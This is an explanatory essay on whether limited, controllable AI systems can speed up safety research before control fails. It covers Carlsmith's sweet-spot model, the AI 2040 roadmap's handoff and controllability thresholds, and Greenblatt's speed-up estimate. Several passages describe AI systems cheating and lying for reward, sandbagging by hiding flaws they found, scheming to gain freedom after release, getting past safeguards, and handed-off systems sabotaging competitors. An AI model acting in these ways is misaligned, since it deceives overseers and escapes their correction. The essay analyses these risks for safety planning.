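# Using controllable AI systems for safety research: how much work they can do and where the limit of control lies

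## What using limited AI systems for safety research involves

Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing severe harm. It includes alignment (giving a system acceptable aims), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), evaluation, and the study of safeguards, which are technical and organisational measures that keep a system from causing serious harm even if its aims are bad. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do a growing share of this research. One family of proposals would use limited systems, which are capable enough to speed up the research but not to escape human control.

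Those two conditions are in tension. To do a safety researcher's job, a system would have to write and run code for long stretches without help, understand how developers train and test AI systems, and notice weaknesses in safeguards. A system with bad aims could use the same skills against its developer, and its access would make this easier. AI agents that do research inside AI companies already have insider-level access to the companies' most sensitive code, data and models, as Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) of the think tank RAND warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. The strategy therefore depends on a range of capability in which systems are already useful for safety research and people can still control them. If systems become useful only above the level at which control fails, no such range exists and the strategy cannot work.

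### Alignment and control

An AI system is aligned if its aims are acceptable, so that it would behave well even if nobody could stop it. It is controlled if it cannot do serious harm whatever its aims. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a well-meaning assistant with unrestricted access to a company's servers is aligned but not controlled, while a hostile system is controlled but not aligned if it can only produce text that people check before anyone acts on it.

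The strategy starts with control because developers cannot yet count on alignment. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, holds that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is yet dependable. If this is right, a plan that requires a trustworthy AI researcher may never begin, whereas developers could start earlier with a contained one and put it to work on alignment. Safeguards also give developers a chance to correct mistakes. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses the phrase "putting up bumpers" for building many largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model early, so that the developer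 can change course.

Control only postpones the need for alignment, though. A stronger system may get past safeguards that contained a weaker one, and at some level of capability, safety has to depend on the system's goals. Safeguards also make a system slower and less convenient to use, and with enough restrictions it is no longer worth using.

How much research people get from a controlled system depends on elicitation, which means using training, prompting, tools or incentives to get a system to perform as well as it can on a given kind of task. For example, a team has improved its elicitation if a model that used to produce sloppy experiment designs produces careful ones after the team trains it on designs that experts have marked. Some systems might sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse than they can. A system is sandbagging if it spots the flaw in a proposed safeguard and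 reports that it found nothing. Scheming is deliberately pretending to behave well to pursue other aims later. A system is scheming if it behaves perfectly in every test because it expects more freedom after release.

Even a system that honestly tries its best can mislead people if nobody can tell good output from bad. Work is hard to check when experts cannot judge its quality quickly or agree on it. For example, two specialists can spend a month studying an argument that today's training methods will still work for far more capable systems, and reach opposite conclusions. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, in which an agent can run experiments towards a goal people have already specified, from conceptual research, which includes choosing what to measure. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because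 it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes from this that agents that are not scheming could still produce safety assessments that are convincing and catastrophically wrong. Optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and agents that share weights and training data may all make the same mistake. Control gives little protection against this because it limits what a system can do but does not stop people from believing a wrong result and building the next system on it.

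Lead time is how long a developer could stop advancing its AI before a competitor caught up. A company eight months ahead of its nearest rival could use those eight months for safety research without falling behind. Handoff is the point at which people let AI systems run AI development, safety research and strategy without checking most of the work. For instance, researchers might stop reading their agents' results and let the agents decide which system to train next. Before a handoff, people would want a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Much of the research they hope to get from controlled systems would go into making that argument sound.

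### Carlsmith's model

In March 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a general model of the strategy in an essay called *AI for AI safety*. It builds on the essay before it, Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, which gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" decide whether it succeeds:

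- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It extends the range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given step brings, and so to know how near the edge the frontier is.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when safety requires it.

Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to wait until the way is clear. Safety progress is of little use without both risk evaluation and restraint.

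AI labour could strengthen all three factors. AI systems could do alignment research, design tests and forecast risks, or help governments negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down. They could also secure the world's software, which would make it harder for a rogue system to spread. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important of these uses.

The urgency comes from two competing feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems speed up research into even better ones. In the safety loop, safe access to better systems strengthens the security factors, which makes it safe to use the next systems. If AI labour drives capabilities research while safety research is still limited by how much human researchers can do, frontier capabilities will probably exceed the safety range quickly unless someone restrains them.

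By late 2026, AI was already helping to build more capable AI. Several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code. But Sarma and colleagues say that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and that no systematic reporting shows how much faster AI research has become. Anthropic warned in an amended share-listing document, quoted by thezvi in the newsletter *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

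The safety loop can keep up if it extends the range fast enough, or if evaluation and restraint become strong enough to hold the frontier back. Carlsmith notes that if restraint holds the frontier still, safety researchers don't get more capable AI labour either, so the safety loop partly stalls.

He calls the range in which all this should happen the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and defines it by two conditions. Frontier systems must be "capable enough to radically improve the security factors", provided that people can elicit the capability. And disempowering humanity "is not an option for these AIs", meaning that, given the countermeasures against it, they have no such option with a non-trivial chance of success. The second is a condition of control because it concerns what the systems can do, whatever their aims. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help build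 them. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a separate plan, uses two related levels, the maximum controllable capability (Max-C) and the minimum handoff capability (Min-H).

Carlsmith derives a five-step strategy from this: reach or create the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, manage to elicit the useful capabilities, do a great deal of safety work with them, and hope that things are much better afterwards. He calls the region beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Systems in that zone might still help with safety research, but only if alignment has advanced far enough.

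If developers and governments can pause only for a limited time, the model gives a reason to do so inside the sweet spot. Weaker systems would add less to what human researchers can do in an earlier pause, while a later pause would have people working alongside systems that could already take over. Carlsmith is cautious about this argument because early restraint may make later restraint easier, by giving people practice and building the mechanisms for it. He also finds it reasonable to doubt anyone who promises to race ahead and stop at the last moment. Christiano favors acting early. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most (Christiano and Wiblin).

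Carlsmith does not claim that the sweet spot exists. Systems might become dangerous before they become very useful. The range might be so narrow, or progress so fast, that developers pass through it very quickly. Even if the range is wide enough, elicitation might fail. He traces these doubts to three basic objections: people cannot evaluate the work well enough, power-seeking systems will sabotage safety work in particular, and any system able to help will also be able to take over. He examines these objections in his next essay, on automating alignment research. He also has practical worries, including that the skills for safety work may arrive later than those for capabilities work, and that companies may not invest enough.

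Others reject the approach outright. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call it an "ordering error" because they think people have to achieve alignment before they can use AI labour safely and effectively. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organisation, go further and think that even human researchers at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment. Carlsmith replies that giving up on AI labour now would mean discarding the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. The disagreement depends largely on whether safeguards can contain a system that is strong enough to do good alignment research, and on whether people could recognise the research as good. Both questions are empirical, and neither side had much evidence in March 2025.

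*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against the idea of a distinct period in which an AI researcher solves the problem. It describes safety as layered defences and a lot of infrastructure work before and after deployment, rather than one brilliant idea that an AI scientist could discover. It also argues that a convenient gap in time is unlikely, because AI abilities are uneven, industries adopt them at different speeds, and several developers are building and deploying systems at once.

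The researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, made a related complaint about the model itself. He thought that treating capability as a single line was a tolerable simplification, but that the "safety range" was ambiguous. The most capable system a company could run safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than the best one it can run safely with the coordination it actually has. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications for simplicity. That is fair for a toy model, but anyone using the model to decide when to stop needs the lower of these two limits.

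### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than Carlsmith's essay. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a new team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) step by step. It gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, summed up the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) as training the automated researcher, then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence.

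This plan emphasised alignment more than the control strategy does. OpenAI intended to align the automated researcher itself, using AI systems to help people judge other systems' work and automating the search for bad behaviour. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Around six unnamed sources told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). One of them said nobody had ever told the team whether the 20% would be spread evenly over four years or come mostly in the last. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its explanation for disbanding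 the team was that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). This does not show whether the plan would have worked, but it is a concrete example of Carlsmith's worry about investment, because OpenAI adopted the strategy, announced a budget for it and, if the sources are right, did not supply that budget. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since tried the technical idea on failures that public benchmarks can measure (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

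In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a personal list of what a developer would have to get done. It divides the future into three periods: preparation, a middle period in which AI systems can replace people in any remote job, and a last period in which they are broadly superhuman. In the middle period, which Bowman titled "Making the AI Do Our Homework", human-level automated researchers would do much of the work of aligning their far more capable successors. He wrote that any adequate safeguards for the last period would probably exist only because AI had greatly accelerated safety research in the middle one.

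Bowman relied on control more openly than OpenAI had. He wanted safeguards that would prevent serious harm even from systems that were trying to cause it, partly because progress on them looked easier to measure than progress on alignment. With such safeguards, he would tolerate some remaining misalignment in the early systems. He was less specific about how the automated researchers would solve the harder problem, and he warned that the middle period might end abruptly if AI sped up AI research enough. He also expected that companies would probably not trust models with full access to change their code, so engineers' time would still limit the work. Two years later, Sarma and colleagues described agents with insider-level access, which suggests that such restrictions are hard to maintain once the agents are useful.

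The plans, estimates, experiments and incidents that followed bear on three questions. The first is where the limit of control lies, and whether anyone can measure a system well enough to know which side of it the system is on. The second is what happens when a developer misjudges the limit. A developer that sets it too low gives up useful research and uses up its lead time on weak systems, while one that sets it too high runs a system it cannot contain. The third is how much good safety research people can get from systems below the limit. Researchers often express the answer as a speed-up, meaning how many times faster the research goes with AI help than without it. The speed-up of research labour can be much larger than the speed-up of overall progress.

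## The AI 2040 alignment roadmap: how far to raise capability before stopping

Under Carlsmith's model, developers should reach the sweet spot and stay there as long as they can, but the model does not specify how far into that range they should go before stopping. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen (2026), tries to answer this for a single company with a small lead. The roadmap recommends that the company keep raising capability until its systems are just able to take over AI development and safety research, and then stop until people can trust the systems with that work.

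Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and has done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. The roadmap is a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap "a very rough draft" and ask people to read it as internal research notes. Some of its arguments are only sketched, and readers have to reconstruct part of the case for its main recommendation.

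### A plan for a company with a small lead

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had already sorted possible responses to misaligned AI into five plans, based on how much political will exists and therefore how much lead time people can spend on safety.

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows about 10 years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control.
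- In Plan B, the US government secures 1 to 3 years of lead time for focused safety work.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of 2 to 9 months on misalignment and aims for a fast handoff, which may be "janky".
- In Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest. A small team inside it uses limited computing power to reduce risk, get safety research out of the AI systems and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe.
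- In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the most useful work is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He concludes that people should focus on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

The roadmap is written for Plan C, but it assumes a slightly wider range for the company's lead, with competitors overtaking it within 1 to 12 months. It also assumes that the company's leaders are responsible and would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. They still lean towards proceeding and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chance of winning. Much of the advice would also suit a US government that was willing to regulate its AI companies strictly but unwilling to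 lose to China or sabotage Chinese projects.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, because a few months are not enough to become confident about the systems. They also expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. The roadmap's thresholds help a company divide up its limited time, but a company that kept to all of them could still be running a very large risk.

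### Three thresholds

The roadmap defines three levels of capability.

- Initial transformative AI speeds up the labour in AI research and development by more than 3 times. A system also qualifies if it can do nearly everything that a typical, fairly senior research engineer at the company did in early 2025, counting only the work that an engineer could do remotely.
- Minimum handoff capability (Min-H) is the level of general capability that would be enough for a handoff if the systems were also sufficiently aligned. At the very least, systems at this level could automate AI research and development and the continuing technical work on safety.
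- Maximum controllable capability (Max-C) is the highest level at which control techniques remain effective. Above it, either the systems can do more than the safeguards can reliably contain, or effective safeguards cost too much compared with the useful work people get.

The threefold figure for initial transformative AI refers to labour. Overall progress will usually speed up by less, since experiments still need computing power and time. The alternative test refers to the job as it was in early 2025, so the test doesn't get harder as engineers hand more of their work to AI. A company could apply either test internally, but outsiders would struggle to check the result without the systematic reporting that Sarma and colleagues found missing.

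Min-H describes capability alone. A model that is scheming, or one whose developers have not yet learned to get good work out of it, can still be above Min-H. The definition also lets the developer fill specific gaps later with narrow training that leaves general capability unchanged. A company that reaches Min-H therefore needs no more general capability for a handoff, but it must still solve alignment, elicitation and a few specific skills before handing anything over. Nobody knows where this level is. Larsen gave an 80% interval of 5 to 100 times for how much systems at Min-H would speed up AI research and development, and said he was pretty uncertain even about that.

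A company can reach Max-C either because its safeguards use up all the labour its AI system provides or because they can no longer contain the system. Suppose that a system does the work of ten safety researchers, and that its safeguards hold only if eight people check its output. The company gains two researchers' worth of labour. If the next system does the work of twelve but needs twelve people to check it, the company gains nothing and has reached Max-C, even though the safeguards still contain the system perfectly. Another company's safeguards might take little work to run, but if its system could get past them whenever it chose, that company is above Max-C.

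The company would notice the growing burden of safeguards in its ordinary records, which would show slow projects and overworked reviewers. It can raise this limit by spending more or accepting slower work, so Max-C depends partly on how much delay the company can tolerate. A failure of containment, however, may give no sign. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a method of testing a system can fail while its users believe it works, leaving them unable to adjust their plans. The two problems are connected, because a company under pressure can make an overburdened system useful again by dropping some of its safeguards, but may then be unable to contain it.

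### The four phases

The thresholds divide the company's course into four phases.

1. Preparation has already begun and lasts until initial transformative AI. Systems in this phase are too weak to pose major existential risks directly, and they do not yet transform the pace of safety research.
2. Mitigation and elicitation lasts from then until the pause. Systems become very useful for safety research, and they also become capable enough that scheming is plausible and could cause serious problems without countermeasures. The company goes on raising capability while it works on both.
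3. The pause starts at Min-H by default. The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead time on making its systems trustworthy and good at safety research.
4. The last phase begins with the handoff. AI systems then run the project, including its strategy, and the people in it no longer need an overall strategy of their own.

The company cannot use its whole lead for the pause, because the systems that take over will need time to do their own safety work before competitors catch up. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which the roadmap draws on, estimates that systems with a good start would have a pretty high chance, perhaps above 90%, of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. On that estimate, a company with a two-month lead could pause for one month, and a company with a one-year lead could pause for eleven.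 Redwood Research adds that people will probably not know how much time the systems need and will have to guess. The roadmap gives qualitative guidance for adjusting the pause. Signs of scheming or slow progress towards a safe handoff are reasons to lengthen it, and strong competitors are a reason to shorten it.

After the handoff, the systems still have to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. If they find a way to align very capable AI that takes few resources, they can give it to competitors, who would have little reason to refuse. If alignment still takes a lot of resources, competitors in a hurry will probably not use it, and the systems would have to stay ahead of them or stop them through regulation or sabotage. The systems would have to do whichever of these they attempt within a month's lead, unless they find ways to gain more time.

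### The argument for pausing at Min-H

The roadmap gives its reasons for stopping at this particular level rather loosely. The argument seems to run as follows:

1. The company should eventually hand over to systems at about Min-H. Systems at that level can do all the relevant work, and much faster than people, while more capable ones would be harder to align and more likely to scheme.
2. The company can afford only a limited pause. A month of pause yields more safety research if the systems doing the work are more capable, and research on those systems also says more about the ones that people will have to trust.
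3. The risk of catastrophe before Min-H is fairly low, given the safeguards that the company can expect to have, compared with the risk afterwards.
4. The company should therefore go on to Min-H and spend its lead there.

The second step is appealing because a pause of the same length produces more safety research when AI is more capable. In an invented example, a company that pauses for six months when AI triples its safety research labour gets the equivalent of 18 months of work from each researcher. If it waits until AI multiplies that labour by ten, it gets the equivalent of 60 months. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for pausing inside the sweet spot, and the roadmap applies it to a more precise stopping point.

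The third step assumes that better research during the pause would reduce later risks by more than going on to Min-H raises the risk of takeover. The roadmap never states this premise, but its conclusion fails without it, because a company that loses control before the pause gets no benefit from the better research. Greenblatt and Larsen make a version of this comparison when they say that total risk in Plan C is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger of losing control early to gain more time to make the handoff safe. Nobody has measured either risk. Their judgement is most plausible if safeguards work all the way up to Min-H. If safeguards stop working earlier, it depends on the systems not being schemers.

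If later pauses are more productive, the second step also raises the question of why the company should not continue to Max-C, which Greenblatt and Larsen expect to be higher than Min-H. They reply that human understanding will limit controlled research by then. People would have to hold a more capable system back until they understood its results well enough to know they were correct, so the extra capability would add little research. This is a reasonable guess about work that is hard to check, but it is less convincing for experiments whose results people can verify quickly, where a more capable system might still add a good deal.

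The roadmap gives three reasons for slowing down earlier:

- Safeguards may not hold as far as Min-H. The natural place to stop is then the point at which the company might be unable to control anything more capable.
- The company may have an unusually large lead. It could then pause before Min-H and still have enough time left when it got there, though this is unlikely in Plan C.
- Security may be poor. If Chinese developers depend mostly on leaked American models and algorithms, a slower American company also slows them, and the delay costs it almost nothing. American companies might then move at whatever pace China would manage by itself, and might never come to a full stop.

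A company might also have reasons to raise capability past Min-H without handing over. Research might be limited by the systems' ability rather than by human understanding, while control still worked. The company might have a method it trusted to prevent scheming at higher levels, but not have finished other preparations for the handoff. The authors doubt that this will happen often, because they expect scheming to be the main obstacle to a handoff. The company might also need particular capabilities for another purpose, such as gaining a military advantage that gives it more time. Finally, the safety team at a Plan D company may have no say in how fast capability rises, and may do best to wait for stronger systems before it attempts the most basic preparations.

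Joshua Clymer's 2025 plan for an imagined developer called Magma rests on a similar bet. Magma scales aggressively while preparing to elicit safety research from the systems it builds. *The Checklist* gives a reason to work in this order: Anthropic's ability to do safety research depends largely on its access to frontier technology, and it could lose that access if it ran short of computing power or botched a major training run. Any such plan depends heavily on preparation. A developer that scaled on schedule but neglected elicitation would have powerful systems without knowing how to get good safety research out of them, and would use up its lead while it learned. Carlsmith's doubt about anyone who promises to race ahead and brake at the last moment applies to both Magma and the roadmap. The roadmap at least ties the end of scaling to a stated condition, which staff and outsiders can hold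 a company to.

### What follows if control fails first

Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to lie above Min-H, but they mark this as uncertain. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which Larsen co-wrote, discusses four kinds of argument a developer could make that a system is safe: it is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures are strong enough to prevent one, it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. If Max-C is above Min-H, a company that pauses at Min-H can keep using the control argument while it gathers evidence that its systems are trustworthy, and it doesn't have to rely on their good behaviour until the handoff.

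If Max-C is below Min-H, then between those two levels the company can no longer control its systems, and they are not yet capable enough for a handover, however well they behave. The company could stop at Max-C, but it could not hand over to the systems it has at that level. To reach Min-H, it would have to show sooner that its systems were trustworthy, using only the safety research that weaker systems had helped to produce.

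The company could try to close the gap by improving its safeguards, which would raise Max-C. Training AIs directly in the skills that a handoff requires might also let the company stop at a lower level of general capability. The roadmap considers such training for hard-to-check conceptual work but advises care, because it is capabilities research and could speed up AI progress overall.

A more desperate option is to give up control before Min-H, hope that the systems are not scheming, and put the resources this saves into preparing the handoff. The roadmap says this might make sense if time were very short and scheming at those levels were fairly unlikely. But it also acknowledges that making sure the systems are not scheming is probably most of the difficulty of a safe handoff, so a company that took this option would be assuming away much of the problem the pause is meant to solve.

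The remaining option is to aim for something other than a handoff, in which case the company might continue up to Max-C. The roadmap considers whole brain emulation, which would create computer copies of human minds that could work at the speed of AI. Its guess, made with very low confidence, is that this would take 3 to 5 years of enormous effort once fairly powerful AI exists. It calls the idea almost hopeless in Plan C, where the lead is at most twelve months. The company could also stop for good, let competitors overtake it, and put everything it has into safety research for whoever eventually carries out a handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation" and think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, although it may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

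These options either need more time than Plan C provides or require people to trust systems without good evidence. A low Max-C is therefore mainly an argument for getting out of Plan C. The roadmap makes buying time a priority, especially once AI labour becomes useful for it. For instance, AI systems could help build the technology to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate risks so that governments become more willing to act. But according to the roadmap, systems may not help much with many of the direct ways of buying time until well after initial transformative AI, which may be too late if control fails early.

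### Whether there is a single maximum

Comparing Min-H with Max-C assumes both are points on one scale. Wentworth tolerated that simplification in Carlsmith's toy model, but it matters more in the roadmap, because a company is supposed to stop, use its lead and eventually hand over power at particular points on that scale.

Real systems are better at some tasks than others, and this unevenness can put Min-H above Max-C. Roughly, Max-C is the level at which the first dangerous skill outgrows the safeguards, and Min-H is the level at which the last necessary skill becomes good enough. On a scale of general capability from 1 to 10, if a system's ability to evade restrictions outgrows the safeguards at level 6, but its judgement about research becomes adequate only at level 8, Max-C is 6 and Min-H is 8. If training on research judgement makes that skill adequate at level 5 instead, Min-H falls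 to 5, below Max-C, although the system is no more capable in general. This picture is still too simple, because skills can be dangerous in combination even when none of them is dangerous alone.

Greenblatt and Larsen recognise part of this. They point out that if a handoff requires hard-to-check conceptual research and AI systems are comparatively bad at it, systems at Min-H may speed up AI research and development enormously, because their other skills will be far more advanced by the time this one is adequate. They also think that current systems are better at coding and at AI research and development than at safety research. In the scenario they treat as typical, systems remain somewhat better at easy-to-check tasks and worse than people at research taste. This unevenness makes it less likely that Max-C is above Min-H. But if good judgement in unfamiliar situations with little feedback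 develops late, some of the danger may too, because a system may need that judgement to take control from people.

The ability to learn may matter most. Redwood Research tentatively concludes that AI systems don't need to learn as well as top human experts for a handoff to work, since they could make up for weaker learning with more data and other advantages. If they do need to, the outlook is much worse. AI systems can train on far more data than any person, so a system that also learned like a top expert would probably be very superhuman in most fields. Min-H would then be far above human level, where control is least likely to work.

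Max-C also depends on what the system is doing. A company might be able to contain a system that analyses experimental results, but not the same system when it administers the company's computers. The roadmap lists separate areas of work in which a company has to ensure control, including safety research, AI development and use in government. Redwood Research expects companies to trust AI fully on some tasks well before a full handoff, while keeping it under control on others. People also have to decide how likely and how serious a failure must be before they call a safeguard ineffective, so two companies with the same system and safeguards could set Max-C at different levels.

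Finally, work done below Max-C can raise it, because AI labour can help build better safeguards. But capability may rise faster. The roadmap's typical scenario allows for a period in which control does not keep up, before AI labour and a dedicated effort fix this. A company in that period would be above Max-C but below Min-H. The roadmap's argument for waiting requires the risk before Min-H to be low throughout, and even in this typical scenario it might not be.

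The maximum capability depends on the system, its use, its safeguards and the agreed tolerance for failure, so a company could not find one general figure and apply it to its next model. It would have to estimate the limit again whenever one of these factors changed, and it should expect different answers for different kinds of work. The idea is still useful because a developer who uses it has to state the conditions under which it would stop raising capability.

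Min-H is probably harder to recognise than Max-C. The roadmap treats control as relatively easy to evaluate, because evaluating it only requires estimating what a system can do. To judge whether a handoff is possible, people have to assess the system's work on conceptual problems where they cannot readily tell good answers from bad ones. A company could therefore know that its safeguards were close to their limit without a clear sign that it was time to pause for a handoff.

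### What the authors expect companies to do

Greenblatt and Larsen do not think companies will follow their advice. They guess that companies will raise capability too quickly, past both Min-H and Max-C, and hand off too late because of a misplaced desire to keep people in the loop. In this scenario, no one decides on a handoff. Capability keeps rising until people are too slow to follow the important developments, and AI systems are then running the project in practice.

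The roadmap predicts that companies will move too fast and hand over too late. Both can happen because people can keep the formal right to approve every decision while understanding less and less of what they approve. Staff might let an AI system choose the next experiment one month and accept its summary of the results the following month, and neither step would look like a handoff. The roadmap presents this prediction as a guess about behaviour. Commercial pressure and the difficulty of recognising either threshold make it plausible.

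Greenblatt and Larsen think such a gradual transfer would probably be more dangerous than a planned one. In a planned handoff, people decide in advance what evidence they need and can refuse if they don't get it, whereas in a gradual one they may not ask for it until the systems are already beyond their control. The two want companies to measure both thresholds, watch closely as they cross them, and give AI systems authority deliberately if that is better than the alternatives.

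## Greenblatt's estimate: how much faster safety research could go

The argument for a late pause assumes that a month of safety research yields more when AI does much of the labour. The roadmap estimates that safety research would go about 3 times faster on average between initial transformative AI and a later level called "superhuman coder". At the first level, labour in AI research and development (AI R&D) goes 3 times faster, and at the second, AI R&D goes 15 times faster. The passage is unsigned but is probably Greenblatt's. At that average rate, a company with a nine-month lead would get as much safety research done as people would in 27 months without AI.

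### Why safety research would gain less

In Greenblatt's account, research output comes from labour, computing power and judgement, including judgement about which questions are worth studying. AI multiplies only the labour, so research as a whole speeds up by less than the labour does. Agents may write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week, but that doesn't make the result useful if the experiment was a poor choice.

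Greenblatt expects AI to multiply labour less in safety research than in capabilities research, because safety researchers are more confused about their problems and find it harder to verify their results. Researchers can check whether a new training method makes a model better at coding by looking at its score, but they have no comparable score for whether a method has removed hidden bad aims. A model that had only learned to hide its aims better could pass the same tests. Better elicitation might narrow this gap between the two fields.

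However, a given amount of extra labour probably helps safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research depends relatively less on computing power. Much capabilities research depends on large training runs, which more researchers would not make faster. This difference offsets part of the disadvantage, and the size of the speed-up depends on how much it offsets.

### The 0.6 exponent

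In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes a simple relation:

safety speed-up = (AI R&D speed-up)^0.6

If AI R&D goes 3 times faster, safety research goes about 1.9 times faster (3^0.6). If AI R&D goes 15 times faster, safety research goes about 5.1 times faster. Each doubling of the AI R&D speed-up multiplies the safety speed-up by about 1.5. These figures are consistent with Greenblatt's average of about 3. If the AI R&D speed-up grows from 3 to 15 by a constant percentage each month, it reaches about 6.7 halfway through the period, which gives a safety speed-up of about 3.1.

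The formula is best read as converting a speed-up of labour into overall progress in safety research, because the scale starts from a threefold speed-up of labour and the roadmap uses the result to judge how much research people would get.

An invented example shows how the two differences between the fields could combine into one exponent. Suppose that when AI multiplies capabilities labour by x, it multiplies safety labour by only x^0.8, because safety work is harder to verify. Suppose also that safety output grows as labour to the power of 0.75, because computing power and judgement stay the same. Safety output would then be multiplied by x^0.6. If AI multiplied capabilities labour by 15, safety researchers would get 8.7 times as much labour and produce 5.1 times as much research. Someone who thinks that verification is a bigger obstacle, or that safety research needs more computing power,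 would choose a lower exponent.

Greenblatt estimated the 0.6 by judgement. To measure it, a company would have to record the speed-up in both kinds of research at several levels of capability. The table shows how much the choice of value matters for a company with a nine-month lead.

| Exponent | Safety speed-up if AI R&D goes 3 times faster | Safety speed-up if AI R&D goes 15 times faster | Safety research in nine months |
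|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 14 to 27 months |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 17 to 46 months |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 22 to 79 months |

The exponent makes a difference of about eight months of research for a company that stops at a threefold speed-up, and more than four years for one that stops at fifteenfold. It therefore matters most to a company that follows the roadmap's advice and pauses late.

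The AI R&D speed-up at Min-H is also uncertain, with Larsen's interval running from 5 to 100 times. With an exponent of 0.6, safety research would go between 2.6 and 16 times faster, and nine months would yield two to twelve years of research. The upper figure is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall somewhat further behind AI R&D at levels beyond superhuman coder, as elicitation and control become bottlenecks. At a sixteenfold speed-up, the company would also give up sixteen months' worth of research before the handoff for each month of lead it saves for afterwards.

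Before the pause, while the company is still raising capability, the systems that make safety research 5.1 times faster also make capabilities labour 15 times faster. Capabilities progress will speed up by less than that, because it also needs computing power, but it could still get ahead of safety research, which is the danger in Carlsmith's model.

### The limit set by human checking

Until a handoff, people have to check much of what the systems produce. If people do a share h of the work at their usual pace and the rest goes s times faster, the work as a whole goes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, a formula known as Amdahl's law.

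If people spend 10 days of a 100-day project checking, h is 10%. If AI does everything else 10 times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days, 5.3 times faster overall. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, 9.2 times faster overall. The project cannot take less than 10 days, however fast the AI becomes.

At that point, the company gains more by reducing the checking than by speeding up the agents. Agents that worked 1,000 times faster would raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9. If people could do the checking in 5 days instead of 10, agents that worked 100 times faster would give a speed-up of 16.8. For a hundredfold speed-up, people would have to do less than 1% of the work.

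People could check one project while the agents carry out the next, which would bring a team closer to the ceiling. But if each project still needs 10 days of checking, the team cannot finish more than one every 10 days.

Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, but any work that people still had to do would impose one. With an exponent of 0.6, safety research would pass a tenfold speed-up once AI R&D went about 46 times faster, which is well inside Larsen's interval for Min-H. If people still had to do 10% of the work, safety research could not speed up tenfold, however fast AI did the rest. This supports the roadmap's view that human understanding holds research back once capability reaches Min-H.

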